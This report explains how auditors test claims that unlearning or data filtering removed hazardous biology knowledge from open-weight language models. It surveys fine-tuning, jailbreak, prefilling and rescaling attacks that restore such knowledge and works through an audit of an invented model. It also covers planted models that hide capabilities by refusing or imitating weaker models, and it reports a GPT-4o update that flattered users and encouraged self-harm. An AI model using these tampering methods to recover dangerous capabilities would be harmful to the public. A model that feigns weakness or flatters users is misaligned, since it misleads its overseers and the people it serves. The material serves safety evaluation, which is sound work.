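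Part of this gap may come from the units. One training step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with batches of 32 use 9,600 examples. A developer who reports resistance to 9,600 examples and an outsider who breaks the model after 300 steps could be describing the same amount of training. The comparison is fairer for TAR because both figures are in steps. Its designers claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, and the attacks by Qi and colleagues took 1,000. Even so, the ratio means little unless the batch sizes and other settings match.

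The number of fine-tuning steps may matter less than it seems, since Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also observe that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

### Filtering the training data

The strongest case for real removal is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues kept text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and compared the filtered models with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered text, a comparison most unlearning studies lack.

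They also found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of questions right on WMDP-Bio, the usual test, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A fine-tuning attack that raises a model's score to 45% may therefore have taught it little more than to prefer long answers. The recoveries above 55% in other studies are harder to explain this way.

To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter sets of questions. One contained 868 questions whose answers three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other contained 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. On the second set, the filtered models performed at chance.

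The main attack fine-tuned the models for nearly 10,000 steps, going twice through the biology documents that had supplied the filter's list of terms. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two trained a small add-on. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had.

However, this attack is a poor test of whether knowledge survived, because the documents could teach the models the subject from scratch. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles is a better test. It left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, so the circuit-broken models must still have held the knowledge.

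One attack, which adjusted the filtered models' activations, worked unexpectedly well. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was evaluated separately. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The filtered models could still use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract. The evidence therefore supports a claim about knowledge stored in the weights, not about what the model could do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with such a tool would add little, since a person with the same tool could read the source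 directly. Casper and colleagues reply that expertise also helps people search, though they know of no direct test of whether large models that lack expertise search less well.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it was far from an expert. All four fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, and the researchers who built the filter also ran the attacks. They acknowledge that better attacks could probably extract more.

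### Later tests of filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, as an attacker with that data could do, then restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing.

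The attack supplied the missing data, so its result doesn't refute the claim that filtering kept the knowledge out, but it weakens the claim that filtering protects published models against someone who has that data. The study estimates that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that good data might be the real obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. The size of that obstacle depends on how much of the data is public.

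Filtering also has a mixed record, since OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have had little effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as writing toxic text. They call it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

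Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. During pretraining on filtered text, they repeatedly trained the model in the opposite direction to normal learning, to make medical knowledge harder to acquire. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on such papers as one trained with filtering alone. If filtering had already kept most of the knowledge out, much of the extra resistance must come from making the model slower to learn. TAR and RepNoise also seemed to slow learning until outside researchers changed the training settings, so the 20-fold figure needs to be tested under different settings too.

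### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn dangerous material, but only in a part that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides the weights into a set to keep and a set to remove, then works as follows:

1. When the model trains on dangerous text, only the removable weights change.
2. When it trains on ordinary text, the removable weights are temporarily zero, so the model learns to work without them.
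3. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

This could be convenient for an auditor, because the model before the last step still has the capability and can serve as a comparison. But the method depends on sorting the text correctly and on keeping the two sets of weights separate. An auditor would have to fine-tune the remaining weights on related material, as Hu and colleagues did, to see whether any knowledge had leaked into them.

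Removing hazardous knowledge this way is harder once a model has been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into new experts and then remove them. It works with mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* stops the original experts from learning more dangerous material but doesn't remove what they already know. Two further techniques move more of that knowledge out of the original experts, but some remains.

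### The stress tests of August 2026

Two studies from August 2026 attacked unlearned models with prompts. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on two models, using worked examples and three kinds of jailbreak. They also wrote questions on safe biology closely related to the hazardous subjects, to see what else the models had lost. The table shows the biology results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

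| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology, plain questions | Hazardous biology, best jailbreak | General knowledge | Safe related biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | Not tested | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| simNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |

The unlearning methods RMU and simNPO seemed almost equally successful at removing knowledge when the models were asked plain questions. Under attack, the simNPO model recovered about four fifths of its lost accuracy, while the RMU model's accuracy barely changed. But the RMU model had also been reduced to guessing on questions about safe biology, so it may have resisted the attacks because it had lost its knowledge of biology in general.

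The recoveries in this table came from an automated search that needs the model's weights. The two jailbreaks that need only text access raised scores slightly for RMU and ELM and left all the other methods at chance. On Zephyr-7B, however, the most effective attack against ELM was text-only.

The figures for safe biology are less certain. GPT-5.2 wrote the 100 questions, and no human expert checked them. The original Llama model answered all of these supposedly expert-level questions correctly, although it scored only 75% on school and college biology. The questions may have contained clues, so part of the later fall in its score could reflect a lost ability to use them.

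Zephyr-7B with simNPO scored at most 41% under attack but 46% on plain questions. An auditor should therefore include the plain-question score when reporting the most capability anyone recovered.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues taught a small Llama model facts about the invented authors in TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods that change the model's weights. Three of the four methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure, which compares an unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the facts. Another language model then wrote and revised attack prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and false claims of authority. These attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time against the unlearned models, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning.

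Generous scoring may have made unlearning look like an almost total failure here. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. In one case, the correct answer was that an author's parents were a florist and a game developer. The unlearned model said they were an architect and a journalist, and the grader gave that reply 0.739. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the grader on seven.

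The grades correlated strongly with a measure of shared wording, but this is limited evidence that they were accurate, because a wrong answer can repeat most of the words in the right one. Gupta and colleagues also report no attack success rate for a model that never learned the facts. Such a model might guess an author's gender or birthplace from the name, and the grader might accept some of its made-up answers. Without that baseline, 72.8% can't be read as the share of facts that survived. Some facts clearly survived, since the attacks recovered details that would be hard to guess, such as a literary prize.

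RMU did worst in this study, although it had resisted prompts best in the biology tests. The facts, models and settings all differed between the two, so success at removing one kind of knowledge is weak evidence that a method will remove another.

### What the record implies for the next claim

The table compares the evidence that first suggested removal with the results of later attacks.

| Claim or method | Evidence that suggested removal | Later attack | Outcome |
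|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Poor answers to direct questions | Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on related public text | The average rating rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10 |
| ELM | About 30% on plain questions | Jang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt | Accuracy rose to 57.3% |
| RepNoise | Over 90% refusal after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues repeated the test with new random seeds | Some runs almost matched the undefended model |
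| TAR | Resistance to most of 28 fine-tuning attacks | Qi and colleagues changed the seeds and training settings | WMDP-Bio accuracy exceeded 60% |
| simNPO | 26% on plain questions | Diamant and colleagues searched for an effective input | Accuracy rose to 60% |
| Four methods on TOFU | Standard scores of 0.77 to 0.999 | Gupta and colleagues used revised prompts | 73% to 84% apparent success, with no untaught baseline |
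| Filtered training data | Resistance to nearly 10,000 steps, and no recovery from unrelated text | A study of protein models fine-tuned on the missing data | Nearly full performance in those models, through new learning |

This record justifies a low prior that unlearning applied to a finished model will hold up when the attacker has the weights. Che and colleagues attacked eight methods, and tampering undid most of the effect of seven. The eighth, TAR, failed in tests by Qi and colleagues. With no successes in eight trials, Laplace's rule, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), gives a simple estimate of 1/10 for the next method. The methods share many ideas, so the trials are not independent, but 0.1 is a reasonable starting point.

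There are too few cases of filtering to make a similar estimate. An auditor can instead examine a random sample of the text that passed the filter and estimate how much relevant material remained in the training data. If the filter removed only half of that material, as happened with some of OpenAI's datasets, the auditor should assign a low prior probability to the knowledge being absent, however well the model resists the first attacks.

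## Reaching a verdict, with a worked audit

Larch-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights, invented for this example along with its developer and all the scores, budgets and prices. The developer trained it on unfiltered text, used unlearning to remove its knowledge of hazardous virology, and now wants to publish the weights. An outside auditor has to decide how much of the developer's claim the evidence supports.

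### The claim and the attacker

The developer claims that no one can raise Larch's accuracy above 33% on 500 named virology questions, in either answer format, using its weights, 1,000 training examples that do not contain the answers, and 100 hours on one processor. Larch scored 68% on these questions before unlearning and 27% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by one point.

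The threshold leaves enough room for luck, because the best score in 40 rounds of random guessing on 500 four-option questions is typically about 29%.

The audit would end here, with the claim not shown, if the developer refused to name the questions, the attacker or the threshold. It would end with the claim refuted if Larch already scored above 33% in one of the two formats.

This attacker is rather weak for a model whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. It points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. Larch's claim covers roughly the skilled developer,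 so even if it is true, it doesn't cover a team that spends 10,000 hours and shares the result. The auditor can still test the claim, but should tell the developer now that the claim may not be enough to justify publication.

### Fifty-one models and five classes of attack

The attacker holds the weights, so all five classes in the earlier grid are in scope. Hossain and colleagues published their attacks as a toolkit, which would help with the fine-tuning row. But Casper and colleagues say that no framework yet covers the full range of tampering, which also includes deleting weights, merging models and storing the weights at lower precision. The row for edits without fine-tuning therefore needs several attacks. If the developer withheld the weights, the auditor would have to leave most of the grid empty and conclude that the claim had not been shown.

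The auditor attacks 51 models under random labels. One is Larch, and 40 are planted models made from Larch as it was before unlearning. Ten of the planted models refuse to answer, ten imitate a weaker model, and ten scramble hazardous text. The auditor uses a password to confirm that all 30 still have the knowledge. For the last ten planted models, the auditor trained invented facts into the early layers, froze those layers, and applied the developer's unlearning method to the rest.

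The other ten are copies of a reference model. The developer had trained it on filtered text for a research project, but only for a third as long as Larch, so it is worse at everything. (That is why the developer isn't publishing it instead.)

Each model gets 100 hours of each class of attack, for a total of 25,500 hours. At $2 an hour, this costs $51,000. The attackers tune their settings to each model and repeat the most promising runs with new random seeds.

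| Attack class | Larch's best score | Reference model's best score | Planted models recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, translation, invented scenarios | 28% | 28% | 13 of 40 |
| Automated search for an effective input | 30% | 29% | 17 of 40 |
| Prefilling | 28% | 27% | 16 of 40 |
| Fine-tuning | 31% | 30% | 34 of 40 |
| Editing weights or activations without fine-tuning | 29% | 28% | 22 of 40 |
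| Any of the five | 31% | 30% | 36 of 40 |

A score above 33% on Larch would have refuted the claim and ended the audit, provided that a repeat run confirmed the score and the reference model stayed below 33%. If the reference model had also scored above 33%, the attack would probably have been teaching the answers, and the auditor would have had to replace it before continuing.

A low recovery score would also have stopped the audit. If the suite had recovered only 20 of the 40 planted models, its failure on Larch would have raised the probability that the capability was gone from 0.2 to just 0.33. The auditor would have done better to improve the suite and start again.

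### An attack from outside

If the suite is adequate, other attacks within the same budget should fail too. To test this, a separate team designs a held-out attack without seeing the suite. The team is told which unlearning method the developer used, because a real attacker might find out.

Its best score on Larch is 32%. A confirmed score above 33% would have refuted the claim, even though every attack in the suite had failed. The auditor would also have had to find out why the suite missed the weakness before using the suite on another model.

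The team also runs its attack on the planted models and recovers 31 of them, all of which the suite had already recovered. The held-out attack therefore does not raise the measured detection probability. Its failure on Larch is still mildly reassuring, because people who had not seen the suite might have thought of something its designers overlooked.

### What 36 recoveries out of 40 are worth

The totals match the earlier example of forty planted models. With a recovery score of 0.90, the probability that the capability is gone rises from a prior of 0.2 to 0.71. With a score of 0.77, the lower limit of the interval, it rises to 0.52.

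Here too, the total combines different recovery rates for different hiding methods. The suite recovered the knowledge from all 20 models that refused or imitated a weaker model, nine of the ten that scrambled text, and seven of the ten made with the developer's own method. Larch's unlearning would be more likely to leave knowledge hidden in one of the last two ways. If the auditor gives scrambling a probability of 0.4 and the developer's method 0.6, the detection probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, and the result is 0.53.

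False recoveries could also lower the figure. None of the ten reference copies produced one, but that result is consistent with a false recovery rate as high as 26%, which would lower the figure from 0.71 to 0.65.

Suppose that the developer wants to report a 95% probability that the capability is gone. Starting from 0.2, this requires a detection probability of about 0.987. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of planted models, n, that the suite must recover without a miss to support this figure with 95% confidence:

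0.987^n = 0.05

Without rounding the detection probability, n is 227, so the auditor needs about 230 planted models and no misses. One miss raises the number to about 360. Running the Larch suite on 227 planted models, with the same ten reference copies, would take 119,000 hours and cost $238,000. Making all 227 by the same four methods would not be enough, because the calculation assumes the models are independent and representative.

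The prior changes these numbers a lot:

| Prior | Result if d = 0.77 | Result if d = 0.90 | d needed to reach 0.95 | Planted models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.997 | 1,080 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.994 | 511 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.987 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.947 | 56 |

A prior of 0.2 is generous to Larch, since the record of unlearning against attackers who have the weights suggests about 0.1. At 0.1, the developer's claim would be about as likely to be false as true, even with d at 0.90. A prior of 0.5 would need strong independent evidence, such as a check of the training data showing that a filter had removed nearly all the relevant text.

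The most serious omission is that a capability might survive in a way nobody thought to plant. Let u be the probability that a surviving capability is hidden in such a way, and suppose the suite never finds one. The real detection probability is then (1 − u) times the measured one. If u is 0.1, Larch's 0.90 falls to 0.81 and the result falls from 0.71 to 0.57. With the same u, even a suite that recovered every planted model, however many were tested, would have a detection probability of at most 0.9, so the result could not exceed 0.71. For the result to reach 0.95, u would have to be below about 1.3%, and nobody knows how to show that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

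### Four conclusions an audit can reach

A single probability is a poor guide to a decision when it depends so heavily on guesses about the prior and u. The auditor should report the probability with its assumptions, but also choose one of four conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Decisions it can support if the weights stay private | Decisions it can support if the developer publishes the weights |
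|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | None. This applies when the claim is vague, cells are empty, the suite is weak or an attack succeeds | Access only with other safeguards that would be sufficient if the model had the capability | No release that depends on the capability being gone |
| Resists these attacks at this budget | A full grid, tuned attacks, a high recovery score and a failed held-out attack | Monitored access, with regular re-testing and a way to withdraw the model | Staged access, but publication only if other evidence makes the remaining risk acceptable |
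| Costs about as much to restore as to teach a reference model | Budget curves for both models, with each attack tuned separately to each | A fine-tuning service that checks customers' data | Publication, if that cost is beyond the attackers of concern or they could already use a similar public model |
| Absent by a stated definition | Records showing that the information could not have reached the weights, plus failed attacks | Statements about what the model knows, but not about what it can do with a search tool | The same statements, which better attacks won't make out of date, but no assurance about the cost of teaching it |

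Larch qualifies for the second conclusion. To test it for the third, the auditor fine-tunes Larch and the reference model on text that does contain the answers. Larch reaches 60% after 300 steps, while the reference model needs 700. Larch may have kept some of the hazardous knowledge, or it may learn faster because it knows more ordinary biology. Either way, the evidence doesn't show that restoring the capability takes as much training as teaching it. Larch can't qualify for the fourth conclusion because it trained on the hazardous text and nobody can show that unlearning removed every trace.

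A model with no trace of the information can still be easy to teach. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single weight, a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer equals X, and the model outputs aX. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The training loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. Although the information was absent, the model already had the structure it needed to learn the task.

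Rosati and colleagues also tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some attention weights in a way that preserves a model's answers but changes how quickly fine-tuning works. After 293 training steps on WMDP-Bio questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on those questions without rescaling and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% without rescaling. On held-out questions, rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model.

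Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once rescaling is accounted for. That seems too strong, because they used three runs per setting, their main comparison applies the helpful rescaling only to the filtered model, and a gap remains on the questions that matter more. But the result does show that the number of steps a model takes to relearn something depends partly on how its weights happen to be scaled. An auditor who wants to reach the third conclusion should therefore try rescaling both models and compare the fastest attack on each.

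The auditor's final wording for Larch might be:

Five classes of attack, each with up to 1,000 training examples and 100 hours on one processor, raised Larch-8B's accuracy on the named questions to at most 31%. A separate team's attack raised it to 32%. The suite recovered hidden knowledge from 36 of 40 planted models, including seven of ten made with the developer's unlearning method. The audit does not show that the knowledge is absent from the weights. It did not test whether an attacker with a larger budget could recover it, and Larch-8B relearned the material faster than the reference model when given the answers.

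### A closed model and one that nobody can recall

If Larch's developer kept the weights on its own servers, this verdict could support monitored access. A mistake would be serious, but the developer could correct it. Casper and colleagues give a real example of how hosted and published weights differ. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights were public and had more than three million downloads a month.

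If the weights are published, a 0.71 probability that the capability is gone leaves a 29% chance that it survives in a model anyone can copy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the capability could do and what attackers can already get elsewhere. Thinking Machines relied largely on what was already available when it released Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with biological, chemical or cyber tasks than existing open models. That finding supports releasing the model without showing that a capability is gone. The same argument would not work for a developer whose model, with its knowledge restored, was better at virology than anything already public.

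Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspended release. They recommend a lower danger threshold for open models because the developer can't control who uses them. Larch would probably be in the yellow zone. The developer could give vetted researchers access first, then offer a monitored service, and publish the weights only if stronger evidence emerged. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the framework, followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model before the company widened access and then published the weights.

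### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and several other industries now use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI and describes four kinds of argument. One is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), and another is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it (control). The other two rest on the system's trustworthy behaviour and on the advice of credible AI systems.

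Their standard inability argument runs as follows:

1. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, identifies ways in which people or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
2. It designs safer proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of these.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning to improve its performance on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the system has.
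5. The system will still fail the tasks if it learns more or someone modifies it during its period of use.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Larch's recovery score is evidence for the fourth step, which Clymer and colleagues say rests on assumptions that researchers don't understand well. The held-out attack is evidence for the sixth. The fifth step is the hardest for published weights because the period of use has no end and anyone can modify the model.

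*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for hacking ability. It divides the main claim into narrower ones that evidence can support directly, and attaches "defeaters", specific ways the argument could fail. One claim is that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. A defeater for it is that a government might have better training data than the evaluators. The same defeater applies to Larch, because the auditor fine-tuned it only on text available to the auditor.

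The claims in this template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning them probabilities might improve the template. An audit like Larch's could supply the probability for one claim, but the whole case would then also depend on the prior and u.

Several researchers have argued that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be good evidence of inability. O'Brien and colleagues apply this mainly to closed models, and describe filtering and circuit breaking as useful but "not unbreakable" for open ones. Clymer and colleagues are also cautious, rating arguments from unlearning as weak to moderate at best. They treat unlearning as a form of control, in which the developer keeps checking whether the model has relearned the facts and erases them again if it has. Nobody can keep checking and correcting every copy of a published model.

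Inability arguments also weaken as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on other arguments in the long run. Removing a capability might preserve an inability argument for one subject in an otherwise very capable model, but only if the subject depends on specific facts. General reasoning and persuasion are too useful for a developer to remove.

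### Who should attack and what to publish

The developer benefits if the attacks fail, so it is probably best to divide the work. The developer supplies the weights, the version before unlearning and the details of its method. An independent auditor builds the planted models, keeps the passwords and labels, and runs the suite. Another team designs the held-out attack.

Even an auditor from a separate company isn't fully independent if it expects repeat business from the developer, because it then has a reason to avoid bad news. The two should therefore agree beforehand that the auditor will publish the result whatever it is. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous while the developer argues that it is safe. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry criticised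 safety cases for directing too little attention to possible failures. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund red teams so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

Public reports have often omitted the most relevant tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models for dangerous capabilities after removing the safeguards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such attacks for Inkling, and gave four outside organisations early access to the model.

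A report on Larch should include the exact claim, the whole grid, including any empty cells, the budget and number of runs for each attack, and the best scores for both Larch and the reference model. It should also give the recovery score for each hiding method and the prior used in the calculation. The auditor should withhold hazardous questions and the working details of successful attacks, but let a few trusted reviewers check them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly recommends sharing the full justification with relevant outsiders and possibly publishing a redacted version. Keeping part of the suite secret also stops the next developer from training a model to resist exactly those attacks.

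### When to reopen the verdict

A verdict about resistance at a stated budget should have an expiry date. The auditor should also reopen it early if any of these happens:

- somebody publishes a new class of attack, or a much cheaper version of an old one
- an attack recovers knowledge from another model that went through the same unlearning method
- researchers find a new way in which knowledge can survive
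- the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or changes who can use it
- training text that used to be scarce becomes easy to get

The auditor first runs the new attack on Larch. If it succeeds within the budget, the claim is false. A new hiding method requires new planted models. Suppose the auditor makes ten and the old suite recovers the hidden capability in two of them. The recovery score falls from 36/40 to 38/50, or 0.76, and the probability that Larch has lost the capability falls from 0.71 to 0.51, even though nobody has run another attack on Larch.

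Goemans and colleagues ask the developer of a closed model to prepare one procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline quickly if the case is failing. They warn that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a product, so an outside body may need the power to require it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep investigating after release and that regulators revoke a system's certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the original case.

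If Larch's developer has already published the weights, the auditor can use a new verdict only to warn users, persuade hosting sites to remove copies and stop the developer from using the same method on its next model. So before the developer publishes the weights, the auditor should run any attack within budget that might change the verdict.
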